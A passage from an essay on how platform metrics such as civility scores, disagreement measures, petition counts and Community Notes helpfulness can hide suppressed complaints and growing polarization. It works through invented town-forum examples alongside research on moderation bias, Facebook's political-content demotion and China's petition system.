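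Lee and her coauthors published the research in PNAS in September 2024. Using real posts from a neighborhood platform, they found that five moderation algorithms widely used by major platforms, including the latest language models at the time, disproportionately flagged descriptions of racism for removal as toxic. Human users did too, so a council could not fix the problem just by replacing its software with volunteers.

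They then ran an experiment on people who only witnessed the suppression. Black Americans who saw it viewed the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. The dissertation also reports that onlookers felt more alienated from the community and the platform. A single removal can therefore raise a forum's civility score while weakening people's sense of belonging, which is part of cohesion.

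In the PNAS study, reframing the guidelines that people use when deciding what to flag reduced their silencing of such posts across the political spectrum. That breadth is encouraging, because a remedy that worked only on people who already sympathized would not help a divided town much.

### Why the civility score hides the loss

Little of this would appear in a monthly report. Suppose residents write 10,000 posts, of which 200 report discrimination. The classifier flags 3% of the 9,800 ordinary posts and 25% of the discrimination reports, and the forum removes whatever it flags. The forum would then remove 294 ordinary posts and 50 discrimination reports, or 344 posts in total. Discrimination reports would make up 2% of the posts but about 15% of the removals.

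If the forum publishes the share of visible posts that pass the classifier, removing the 344 posts immediately raises that share from 96.6% to 100%, regardless of what they contained.

Counting flags before removal is less misleading, but the overall rate barely reflects the classifier's bias against reports. If the classifier had treated reports like other posts, it would have flagged 6 of them instead of 50, and the overall rate would have been 3.00% instead of 3.44%. If half the people with something to report see what happened and keep quiet the next month, the classifier flags 294 + 25 = 319 of 9,900 posts, or 3.22%. The council can then announce that toxicity is down, although the rate fell only because fewer people made reports.

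Somebody has to read what the forum removed to find the problem. A reviewer will find about 2 reports of discrimination in 100 posts picked at random from the whole forum, but about 15 in 100 removed posts. The reviewer also needs a sample of the reports that stayed up, because showing that the forum removed a quarter of all such reports requires numbers for both the removed and the remaining ones.

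Operators can run a similar check before a rule takes effect. In 2019, Facebook researchers studied proposed rules for Instagram, according to a press report based on unnamed current and former employees and quoted by Election Law Blog. Under those rules, users whose activity suggested they were Black would have been about 50% more likely to have their accounts automatically disabled than users whose activity suggested they were white. An overall count of disabled accounts would not have shown this difference.

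### How harassment silences people

A forum should still act against abuse, because the people whose complaints classifiers remove are often the people abusers target. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Algorithmic Misogynoir in Content Moderation Practice* (2025) reports that Black people and women are more likely than white people and men to face online harassment, and that Black women's posts also face more scrutiny and removal. Common Sense Media's *When Racial Violence Goes Viral* similarly found that platforms left young Black people exposed to racist messages while punishing them for grieving or speaking out. In a survey for *The Real Cancel Culture* (2025), 74% of 1,718 Black users reported experiencing racial bias on social media, although that figure does not separate bias in moderation from bias in other users.

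Fear of abuse keeps some people quiet before any moderator gets involved. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 finding that about 43% of regular Black users felt anxious about discussing race publicly online. It also cites research in which some people kept their experiences of racism private because they feared harassment or dismissal. In a forum that refuses to moderate, other users still silence some dissenters.

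According to work that Gunturi and colleagues cite, in 2016 Reddit's moderators removed only one in 20 comments that broke widely shared norms, and in 2020 they removed one in ten. Stronger enforcement can help. *X under Musk's leadership* reviews evidence that hate speech across Reddit fell after the site banned hateful communities, and that followers of prominent offensive users posted less toxic content after the platform removed those users.

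Gentler measures, such as reminders to stay civil, have a weaker record. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* found that these reminders did not reduce toxicity, though toxicity was already low and the experiment had limited statistical power. The researchers thought enforcing the norms might have worked better, and that removing the central spreaders of toxicity looked promising.

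These results mostly concern how much abuse remains. They do not establish that the people it had targeted began to speak up, which is the effect needed to justify moderation as a way of protecting dissent. There is also some evidence against the general claim that toxicity drives people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Hostile exchanges may attract some people while driving away their targets, so total activity is a poor measure of who feels able to speak.

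In the invented forum, residents can see all 200 reports of discrimination when there is no moderation. If a classifier wrongly removes 25% of them, residents see 150. For residents to see 200 again, people have to post about 267 (200 ÷ 0.75), so moderation has to encourage at least 67 more reports to make up for the ones it removes. If the error rate for reports falls to 3%, the forum needs only about 6 more. Whether moderation silences or protects people therefore depends heavily on that error rate, which an operator can reduce.

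### What a designer can change

An operator could score whom a post attacks and why, instead of how angry it sounds. "The officers who stopped my son are bullies" harshly criticizes something officials did, while "People like you would be happier in another town" politely tells someone that they do not belong. *Online toxic speech as positioning acts* describes a Telegram group in Medellín whose members used toxic language to dehumanize migrants, but also to show that they would step in against gender-based violence. The researchers thought this second use did little to change conditions for the people most affected, but a tone score would treat both uses alike. An experiment reported by Stanford University (2025) took a content-based approach, moving posts down a feed when they expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for violence.

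Gunturi and colleagues tested whether software can make this kind of distinction. They collected 2,000 posts containing subtle racism and 1,264 in which Black users recalled experiencing it, and checked the labels with Black participants. Both kinds of post used first-person pronouns and mentioned themes such as appearance and criminality, which helps explain why moderation systems confuse them. A modern language classifier still told them apart with 95.4% accuracy. If its errors were evenly spread, it would misjudge about 9 of the forum's 200 reports, compared with the 50 that the tone classifier flagged. This estimate is optimistic because the test included only these two kinds of post, while a forum contains many others. The method also requires experts to label examples of each kind of grievance, and someone must decide which targets deserve protection, a decision that residents will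 fight over with some reason.

Context can help when the words alone are not enough to judge a post. In research that Mozilla describes, people who knew more about the author of a tweet were less likely to label it as offensive, and racial bias fell by 11%. Software could use the author's identity, the target and the earlier conversation in the same way. Using identity would put privacy at risk, because the forum would have to collect and store personal information about the people with the most to lose from a leak. Some east-side residents may not want a town council to keep a file linking their race to their complaints about the police. Using the earlier conversation poses less risk to privacy because residents have already made it public.

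Separate thresholds are simple to set up. The council could keep its usual cutoff for ordinary posts and require a higher score before flagging a report of discrimination, choosing the second cutoff so that both kinds of post are wrongly flagged at the same rate. But it would first need a way to recognize these reports, and any post it misclassified would fall under the wrong rule. Abusers can also learn to phrase insults as complaints. Setting thresholds by the author's race instead would require the forum to know or guess it, and many residents would object to different rules for different people, even if the aim was equal treatment. However, the Fasching and Lelkes results suggest that classifiers already apply different thresholds to different groups without anyone having chosen them.

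An operator could also rank posts by a good quality, such as clear reasoning or curiosity about the other side. This removes no posts, and a detailed account of nine police stops might score well on reasoning. It would probably score badly on curiosity, since the mother has no duty to wonder what the officers were thinking, and she would lose readers much as she would under a toxicity penalty. The operator still needs raters to define the quality, people will learn to imitate it, and abuse stays up unless another rule deals with it. Rewarding participation itself avoids judging style. In the political discussion experiment, incentives for posting made participation somewhat more equal, though they could also produce a lot of filler.

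Rewriting the rules takes the least effort. *Women's Educating and Coping Strategies for Cultivating Supportive Web-Based Spaces*, a co-design study on discussions of sexual and reproductive health, adds a small piece of evidence to the result in PNAS. Participants found flagging options such as "unfriendly" and "unkind" too subjective and preferred "promotes bullying or harassment." A resident who dislikes hearing about police stops could easily call the mother's post unfriendly, but would find it harder to call it harassment. New wording has no effect on a classifier like Perspective, whose definition is fixed in its training. It could affect a model that takes its policy as an instruction, but wording that works on people would have to be tested separately on the model.

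A small forum can also have a person read each flagged post before it is removed. At one minute per post, reviewing the invented forum's 344 flagged posts would take less than six hours a month. The reviewers would need the reworded guidelines, because Lee found that human flaggers made the same mistake as the machines. A platform with a thousand times as many posts would need about 5,700 hours of review a month, or roughly 36 full-time reviewers, and would have to weigh the cost of employing them against 50,000 wrongly or doubtfully removed reports.

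## Measuring disagreement and complaints without hiding them

Even if the council's reviewers judged every flagged post fairly, the count of hostile exchanges could fall while the dispute over police stops stayed as bitter as before. The forum might keep the two sides apart, make the subject less visible, or discourage complaints. Researchers have calculated how separation affects a disagreement score. Facebook tried showing people less politics, and China's government ranked local officials by how many people petitioned against them.

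### Keeping opponents apart

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, describes how people influence each other's opinions. Each person has an innate opinion between −1 and +1, which is what they would think with no outside influence and never changes. They also have an expressed opinion, which does change. At each step, everyone averages their own innate opinion with the expressed opinions of their contacts, giving more weight to the people they hear from most:

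> new *z*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*z*ⱼ) ÷ (1 + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is person *i*'s innate opinion, *z*ᵢ is their expressed opinion, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the amount of contact between *i* and *j*. After enough steps the expressed opinions settle, but they rarely become identical, because each person's innate opinion keeps pulling their expressed opinion toward it.

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, used this model to study a platform that tries to lower disagreement. They tracked two quantities:

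> disagreement = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)², added up over all pairs of people
>
> polarization = Σ (*z*ᵢ − average *z*)², added up over all people

Two opponents who never meet add nothing to disagreement, because the weight between them is zero. They still add to polarization, which depends only on how far each person is from the average. An operator can estimate disagreement from replies on its own site, but to measure polarization it has to find out what people think, including those who aren't talking to each other.

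An example with four residents shows how disagreement and polarization can move in opposite directions. Two residents have an innate opinion of +1 on police stops and two have −1, and the weights of each person's ties add up to 2. At first, each tie between opponents has a weight of 0.5, so each tie between allies has a weight of 1. A resident at +1 averages their own view, their ally's and their opponents', which gives (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The other side settles at about −0.33. Disagreement across the four ties between opponents is 4 × 0.5 × 0.67², or about 0.89, and polarization is 4 × 0.33², or about 0.44.

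Now suppose the forum cuts each tie between opponents to 0.05 and shifts the lost contact to ties between allies. Disagreement falls about 38%, to 0.56, but the two sides' expressed opinions end up two and a half times as far apart, and polarization rises to 2.78.

| Weight of each tie between opponents | Settled opinions | Disagreement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | ±0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
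| 0.50 | ±0.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | ±0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | ±0.83 | 0.56 | 2.78 |
| 0 | ±1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Disagreement does not fall steadily as contact shrinks, so the result depends on how the operator reduces contact. If the operator halves the weight from 0.50 to 0.25, disagreement immediately drops from 0.89 to 0.44, because nobody has changed their mind yet. Then people who hear less from their opponents drift back toward their innate opinions, and disagreement climbs to 1.00. An operator who looked only at the first week would take the drop as a success and cut again, while one who waited would undo the change and might find that more contact lowers the score. Waiting does not remove the incentive to separate people, though, because a large enough cut in contact scores lower than every mixed arrangement in the table.

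In each round of Chitra and Musco's model, users' opinions settle, and a "network administrator" then reweights their contacts to minimize disagreement, treating those opinions as fixed. The administrator can't change anyone's total contact, because otherwise it could reach zero disagreement by removing all contact. It also can't move the network too far from its original form. The rounds repeat until nothing changes.

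They tried this on two real networks, one of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi legislative election and one of 556 Reddit users who posted in its politics forum. When the administrator could change 40% of the contact weight, polarization rose more than 40-fold. At 50%, it rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. The 40% and 50% figures measure the distance between the old and new networks, not the share of conversations that moved. A few large changes count for more in that distance than many small ones.

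On Reddit, disagreement also rose until the administrator could change about 70% of the weight. The administrator polarized the network and missed its own target, much as the four residents' score worsened at 0.25. In *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement*, Li and Zhao (2021) summarize the result as less disagreement and more polarization, omitting this rise in disagreement.

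The multiples sound more alarming than they are, because the networks started so close to agreement that almost any division would produce a large multiple. Polarization among 556 people cannot exceed 556, so a 700-fold rise means it began below 0.8. A typical user's opinion was then within about 0.04 of the average, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Chitra and Musco call this starting point "fragile consensus" and explain it with a random network of two equal camps, whose innate opinions are +1 and −1. If each camp has *n* people, and each person has on average *c* contacts in the other camp, polarization is roughly

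> 2*n* ÷ (2*c* + 1)²

For large networks, they prove that this is very likely to be right up to a constant factor. With two camps of 1,000 people each, polarization is about 4.5 when each person has ten contacts on the other side, 17 with five and 222 with one. The number of contacts within a camp makes no difference. The network looks nearly united at ten contacts, even though innate opinions are as far apart as they can be. Losing contacts at random is enough to bring the division back.

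Their remedy adds a penalty to the administrator's objective, based on the sum of squared contact weights. Because total contact is fixed, the penalty is lowest when people spread their contact evenly, so the administrator makes small changes to many ties instead of cutting a few. With this penalty, polarization rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5% in both networks, however much the administrator was allowed to change.

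That is a small drawback compared with a 40-fold rise, but the administrator was supposed to lower disagreement, and the remedy does not guarantee that. In the four-resident forum, an administrator with the same penalty and no limit on how far it may change the network stops cutting at a weight of about 0.46. Disagreement is then 0.91 and polarization 0.50, both slightly worse than at the start. The penalty only makes a bad objective nearly harmless, so an operator who could add it might do better to choose another objective.

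### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that contact always brings opinions closer together. If hearing from opponents instead makes people hold their views more strongly, keeping them apart could reduce polarization. The model also counts a courteous reply and an insult as the same amount of disagreement. Because Reddit users' innate opinions can't be observed directly, Chitra and Musco estimated expressed opinions from the sentiment of posts, then used the model to infer the innate ones. Their experiment therefore shows what would happen on networks of this shape if the model were right, but it cannot test whether the model is right.

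The model has some independent support. Wang and Kleinberg's *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* cites a survey that found it to be the only opinion model whose predictions had been confirmed by a sustained line of experiments on people. But people who scroll past strangers' posts may not average opinions in the same way as the people in those experiments.

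Evidence from actual platforms is mixed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* that some reviews find personalization narrows what people see, while in other cases recommenders keep it diverse. Polarization can also grow when nobody is minimizing disagreement. In *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2021) found high polarization in simulations where people preferred to connect with those who agreed with them and the site recommended friends of friends. A council that saw opinions move apart after a ranking change would need a comparison group to tell whether the change was the cause.

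Wang and Kleinberg define conflict as disagreement plus polarization, and prove that adding a contact between any two people never raises it. Suppose the four residents start completely separated, and the forum adds ties of 0.05 between opponents without taking any contact away from allies. Polarization falls from 4.00 to 2.78 and disagreement rises from 0 to 0.56. Total conflict therefore falls from 4.00 to 3.33, but a score based on disagreement alone would count the change as a failure.

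They also show that, on a single issue, the new contacts that help most are between people who hold very different opinions but are already close in the network, such as an east-side and a west-side parent with several friends in common. Recommenders already favor people who are close in the network, because users tend to accept such suggestions, so the links people want can also be ones that reduce conflict.

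To measure the overlap, the researchers tested 13 recommendation methods on Reddit and Twitter data and calculated how much each reduced conflict as a share of the maximum possible. One neural-network method reached 95% on Reddit in the easiest test, while a simple method that compares people's shared contacts mostly stayed below 20%. Some of the more accurate methods also reduced conflict more. But a method designed only to reduce conflict usually reduced it the most and was the worst at finding links people would accept, so the two goals still differ.

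This doesn't refute the trade-off Chitra and Musco found, because Wang and Kleinberg only add contacts, while Chitra and Musco's network administrator has to take contact from one person to give it to another. Ranking a feed is more like the administrator's problem, because people have limited time and each post they see displaces another. Friend suggestions are somewhat closer to Wang and Kleinberg's setting.

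Wang and Kleinberg also prove that, for given innate opinions, their conflict measure and "unhappiness" always add up to the same total. Earlier researchers had defined a person's unhappiness in the model as their disagreement with contacts plus the squared gap between their innate and expressed opinions. Lowering conflict therefore raises unhappiness by the same amount, which should worry anyone who wants to use the conflict measure as a target. The four residents have a conflict of 1.33 and an unhappiness of 2.67 when they are mixed, and 3.33 and 0.67 when the forum separates them.

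In the model, an operator can lower conflict through network changes only by moving people further from what they would otherwise think, or by leaving them in more disagreement with their contacts. The mixed residents express an opinion of 0.33, although their innate opinion is 1. The formula is the same whether their neighbors persuaded them or they are censoring themselves by keeping quiet about how strongly they feel.

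### What to count besides disagreement

The simplest protection is a guardrail metric for contact across groups, such as how often east-side and west-side residents read and answer each other. To tell the groups apart without guessing from posts, the council could ask residents in an optional survey which side they live on.

Another measure divides disagreement by the amount of contact between opponents. For the four residents, this ratio rises from 0.44 to 2.78 when the forum separates them, although total disagreement falls. Like the rate of flagged replies, the ratio misleads if the people who still talk to their opponents are not typical.

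Adding polarization to the score helps if the council can measure it. Li and Zhao describe an index, polarization plus μ times disagreement, in which the operator chooses μ. Lower scores are better. At μ = 1, the mixed forum scores 1.33 and the separated one 3.33. Once μ is above 7, the separated forum scores better because its lower disagreement outweighs its higher polarization. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an algorithm by Musco and colleagues that finds the network structure with the lowest combined score for a given set of opinions. Someone still has to decide how to weight the two parts, and the result about unhappiness also applies when they are weighted equally.

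Whichever measure the council uses, it should give people time to react before deciding whether to keep a change. The four-resident forum looks best just after the cut, when the score has fallen but opinions haven't changed.

### Removing the subject

A platform can also reduce conflict by showing people less of whatever they argue about. In January 2021, a few weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Mark Zuckerberg told investors he wanted to "turn down the temperature and discourage divisive conversations", as SiliconANGLE's *Facebook will now start reducing the amount of political content* (2021) reported. He was describing how people talk to each other, but the policy that followed mostly targeted the topics they discuss.

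*Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) announced Facebook's first tests of reducing political content in February 2021. Facebook temporarily showed less of it to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. It exempted posts from official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities. Facebook said it ran the tests because users did not want politics to take over their feeds, and it surveyed people in the tests about how they felt about the change.

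In August 2021, the company said it was giving less weight to predictions that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more to predictions that they would react negatively, for example by asking to see fewer such posts. There is a good argument for the first change, since anger often leads people to comment. The second is riskier because, if the town's forum did the same, residents who support the police could push down the mother's post about her son by telling the site they disliked it.

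Late in 2021, Facebook went further in private. The Wall Street Journal described this in January 2023 from internal documents and people familiar with the project, and Election Law Blog quotes the opening of its report. Zuckerberg and the board chose the most drastic option that staff had offered them, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as far as possible. According to the report:

- views of content from what Facebook considered high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less;
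- users complained more about misinformation;
- donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022;
- users did not like the change.

An internal presentation explained the last result. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes its warning that most users wanted the same amount of civic content or more, but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation in it. Facebook had heard that people disliked how politics looked on the site, and treated this as a dislike of politics. The share of US users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60% throughout.

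Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* adds that engagement with traditional outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, and that Zuckerberg ended the plan by late June 2022. The article says engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, but the passage on Election Law Blog says only that views of those outlets fell less than views of established publishers. Either change would increase the less trustworthy outlets' share of what people saw. Outsiders can't check Facebook's methods from press reports, and donations may have fallen for other reasons. Meta replied, in a statement printed by The Washington Times (2023), that it had tested various approaches and settled on ones that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want."

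The version Facebook kept was milder than full demotion. In July 2022, the company announced that it had put less emphasis on comments and shares for political posts worldwide. According to the internal document that Techdirt quotes, it had gone further and removed all the extra ranking weight from predicted comments and shares.

The drop in political content on Facebook is hard to measure. Facebook said such content made up about 6% of what people saw in November 2020, according to Axios' *Facebook says 6% of the content its users see is political* (2020), and less than 3% in April 2023. The earlier figure came a week after a presidential election, when people would be expected to post more about politics. In November 2022, Facebook also edited its February 2021 announcement to give a figure of about 3%, without making clear which period that figure describes. The share probably fell, but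 the difference between 6% and 3% is not a reliable measure of the policy's effect.

In early 2024, Meta stopped proactively recommending political content. *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (Xinhua, 2025) reported that on 7 January 2025 Meta said it would recommend more of it based on personalized signals and give people more control over how much they saw. Meta said it had made the original cut because users asked for less politics, and that it was reversing the cut because users wanted political content.

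Letting people choose how much politics they see is better than deciding for all of them. But personalization can bring back the first problem if its signals mostly reflect what each person agrees with. People will then see more politics but less of it from the other side, which is the same result the network administrator produces.

It is fine for a feed to leave out politics for people who want a break from it, but it is a mistake to count the result as better relations. Suppose residents of the invented town have 100 exchanges a week about police stops, of which 40 are hostile. The forum demotes the subject, and the next month there are 10 exchanges a week, of which 5 are hostile. The number of hostile exchanges has fallen by almost 90%, but their share has risen from 40% to 50%.

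The council should therefore report hostility separately for each contested subject, alongside how many people discussed it and how many saw it. It should also ask residents separately how much discussion of the subject they want and what they think of the discussion they get. A resident who answers "more" and "terrible" wants the forum to improve the discussion. Facebook's internal research suggests that many of its users felt the same way. Besides direct demotion, bridging-based ranking can also push contested subjects down.

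### Suppressing complaints

China's petition system, *xinfang* or "letters and visits," lets people complain to government offices at every level up to a national bureau in Beijing. A farmer who thinks county officials paid too little for his land can write to the province or travel to the capital. For years, the national bureau ranked provinces by how many of their residents petitioned in Beijing outside the approved channels, and lower levels of government set similar targets for the officials below them. In many places, a bad result could block an official's promotion no matter what else they had achieved.

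The rankings made sense because leaders in Beijing could not inspect every county, and a county from which hundreds of angry people travel to the capital probably has a problem. The number of these people would have been useful as a private warning sign, but it became much less useful when officials' careers depended on it.

In *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009), the legal scholar Carl Minzner analyzed targets for petition numbers. Superiors held local officials responsible for petitions regardless of whether the complaint was justified or the officials had caused the problem. If a farmer complained of being underpaid, an official could reduce the number of petitions by paying the farmer properly, which costs money and may mean admitting a mistake, or by stopping the farmer from reaching the petition office.

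Many local governments sent staff to Beijing to find petitioners and take them home before their visits were counted. Human Rights Watch's *An Alleyway in Hell* (2009) documented "black jails," often in hostels and guesthouses, where guards held petitioners without legal process. Chinese journalists also reported that local officials paid petition-office staff to delete entries from the register, which improved the ranking without the need to intercept petitioners.

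Minzner pointed out that the targets, which were meant to reduce conflict, could also encourage it, because petitioners learned that a large, disruptive group would damage an official's record much more than a polite letter. Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang found in their fieldwork for *The Power of Instability* (2013) that grassroots officials bargained with protesters and often bought them off with cash. Some of that money compensated people who deserved it, but it went to those who could cause the most trouble, and a neighbor with the same grievance but no crowd might get nothing.

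The national bureau stopped ranking provinces in 2013. In early 2014, central authorities instructed evaluators to consider how well and how quickly local officials resolved petitions, not just how many there were. This improved the measure. But from May 2014, a new rule barred higher-level offices from accepting petitions that had skipped the level responsible for them. Fewer people would then register complaints in Beijing even if local officials behaved as before, so counts from before and after the rule are not comparable. Reports of petitioners being intercepted also continued, especially around major political meetings. Even without published rankings, officials still had reason to fear a crowd of petitioners in the capital.

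Counting resolved complaints is the obvious alternative, but how they are counted matters. In a hypothetical example, two counties have the same number of people with a serious grievance. County A lets them petition, while County B intercepts most of them.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a grievance | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Petitions registered | 500 | 50 |
| Petitions resolved | 300 | 40 |
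| Share of petitions resolved | 60% | 80% |
| Share of all grievances resolved | 30% | 4% |

County B ranks first both by number of petitions and by the share of petitions resolved, because it lets through only a few cases and can choose the easy ones. Only the last row shows the difference, and petition records alone don't contain the data for it. Someone outside the county government has to survey residents about whether they had a grievance, whether they tried to complain, and what happened when they did. People who fear retaliation may not tell a surveyor the truth, so the survey has to protect their identities.

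The person who complained should also decide whether a case counts as resolved. If officials decide, they can close a case just by sending a letter. Complainants will sometimes reject a fair outcome, so an independent reviewer could check a sample of the disputed cases.

The town council can do the same on a smaller scale. If reports to the forum's moderators fall from 30 a month to 12, the council can ask a sample of residents whether they saw something they wanted to report and whether they reported it. It can then ask those who reported something whether the moderators' answer dealt with the problem. If the council makes the report button easier to find, it should expect more reports and not hold the increase against the moderators.

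## Measuring agreement across opposing groups

Separating opponents can lower a disagreement score, but it doesn't raise a score that counts only what both sides approve of. That is part of the appeal of bridging-based ranking. If the town council used it to order posts about police stops, neither critics nor supporters of the police could push a post to the top alone.

### Why approval should come from both sides

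Aviv Ovadya made the case against engagement ranking in a 2022 report for Harvard's Belfer Center. A feed that ranks by engagement promotes whatever people are likely to click, share or comment on, so people who want attention learn to be sensational. Ovadya described this as a "centrifugal" force and wanted ranking to supply an opposite one. Facebook could, for example, reward posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. He thought simpler reforms fell short. Even a chronological feed ranks posts by how recent they are, so people who want attention can post more often.

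Facebook and X have used the basic idea outside their main feeds, as Thorburn and Ovadya wrote for Nieman Lab in 2023. Polis, an online platform that several governments use to collect public input on polarized topics, has also used it.

Majority voting has a different weakness, because it ignores who approves. Community Notes began with a version of it, in which a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters marked it so, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). But contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents, so the side with more raters had an advantage. On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced the majority rule with a bridging algorithm.

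### The Community Notes formula

The algorithm predicts how each person will rate each note. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

> predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

- The global mean is the starting point for every prediction.
- Rater leniency is how much more generous a person is than other raters.
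- Note helpfulness is how much raters like the note after the formula allows for everything else.
- The positions place people and notes on a single line. The product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software adjusts all these numbers until the predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. People who rate the same notes the same way end up near each other on the line, even though the software has no labels for their politics. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, presents this as an advantage over methods that first sort people into fixed groups.

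Suppose 80 people from one side and 20 from the other rate two notes. Note A averages 0.7 on both sides. Note B averages 0.9 on the larger side and 0.1 on the smaller. The average over all 100 people is 0.70 for A and 0.74 for B, so B ranks higher. If each side counts equally, A still averages 0.70 but B drops to 0.50, so A ranks higher.

The formula produces the same reversal. Suppose the global mean is 0.25, nobody is unusually lenient, and the two sides have positions of +1 and −1.

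| | Global mean | Note helpfulness | Rater position × note position | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A, larger side | 0.25 | 0.45 | +1 × 0 = 0 | 0.70 |
| Note A, smaller side | 0.25 | 0.45 | −1 × 0 = 0 | 0.70 |
| Note B, larger side | 0.25 | 0.25 | +1 × 0.40 = +0.40 | 0.90 |
| Note B, smaller side | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 × 0.40 = −0.40 | 0.10 |

Both sides like Note A equally, so position cannot explain its approval, and all of that approval above the global mean counts as helpfulness. For Note B, position explains the gap between the sides, and only what is left counts as helpfulness.

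Once both sides have rated the note, their relative sizes have little effect on its helpfulness score. If the larger side supplied 95 of the 100 raters, Note B's raw average would rise to 0.86, but its helpfulness score would stay at about 0.25. The higher average would be enough under the old rule if 86% of raters had marked the note helpful.

If only one side rates a note, the ratings alone cannot show whether those people like it because it is good or because it favors them. X's software is set to attribute such ratings mostly to the second reason. When fitting the numbers, it penalizes large values, and it penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as position. Suppose ten raters at +1 give a note 0.9 and nobody else rates it. That rating is 0.65 above the global mean, and the software assigns about 0.54 of the difference to the note's position and only 0.11 to its helpfulness. Another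 thousand raters from the same side would leave that split almost unchanged.

Raters in the middle of the line are an exception. Their position is zero, so their approval counts almost entirely as helpfulness. Under the basic formula, a note could therefore score well because moderates like it, even if few committed people on either side have rated it.

### The threshold and the current system

A note is labeled "helpful" and appears under the post if its helpfulness is at least 0.40. At −0.08 or below, it is labeled not helpful. Anything in between is labeled "Needs More Ratings." Note A qualifies as helpful at 0.45, while Note B, at 0.25, still needs more ratings. With a global mean of 0.25, a helpfulness of 0.40 means that a typical rater in the middle of the line would be expected to give the note 0.65, not that 40% of voters found it helpful.

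X has added to this basic model. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes extra models for particular topics and groups of users, a step that combines scores, and filters on raters. The system also requires a note's position to be within 0.5 of zero, which excludes strongly one-sided notes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that in November 2025 X announced a pilot of a new way to combine scores, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly.

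The helpfulness term still seems to matter most. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to X's public data and compared the results with X's own decisions. A randomly chosen published note had higher helpfulness than a randomly chosen rejected note 99.3% of the time. As Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains, Meta built its first version of Community Notes on X's algorithm, so weaknesses in the design may affect other platforms too.

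Some evidence suggests that the design works as intended. *Birdwatch* reports that survey respondents with diverse political affiliations found the notes the design selected more helpful than those a non-bridging method selected. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors' ratings split less neatly into two opposing camps after the change, with a measure of that split falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative relationships between raters and note authors rose from 32% to 39%. An operator who counted only negative relationships would have judged the change a failure, even though contributors had become less divided into camps.

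That study had no comparison group, and the number of raters doubled between the two periods. The main patterns held among people who took part in both periods, which makes the new raters a less likely explanation. Bertani and colleagues think the way X rewards raters may have contributed to the extra negativity.

### When people rate by allegiance

Bridging works if people sometimes approve of a good note that hurts their own side. On some subjects, they rarely do.

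Suppose a rumor about a local election pleases one side of town. Someone writes an accurate note correcting it, which that side rates 0.1 and the other side rates 0.9. With the same numbers as before, the note's helpfulness is 0.25. Someone else writes a false note attacking the side that likes the rumor, and it gets the same ratings. Its helpfulness is therefore also 0.25, and the formula withholds both notes.

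If people rate a little more fairly, the score begins to distinguish accurate notes from false ones. For example, the side that likes the rumor might give the accurate note 0.3 and the false one 0.1. The accurate note's helpfulness rises to 0.35, but it still does not appear. To reach the required 0.40, it would need an average rating of 0.4 from the side that would prefer it to be wrong.

Something like this seems to have happened in Los Angeles in June 2026. A rumor spread on X that a batch of 24,000 newly counted votes in the mayoral race included none for candidate Spencer Pratt. About fifty people wrote notes to correct it. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that none of the notes appeared, because the raters could not agree even on verifiable facts. An agreement score usually treats disagreement as a sign that a note is doubtful,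 but here the disagreement showed only that the raters were divided.

Andreou and Sirivianos found that display rates vary widely by topic. They analyzed 2.3 million notes in X's data from June 2026 and sorted about a fifth of them into topics by keyword. The table shows some of the results.

| Topic | Notes that X displayed | Average distance from the middle of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
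| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

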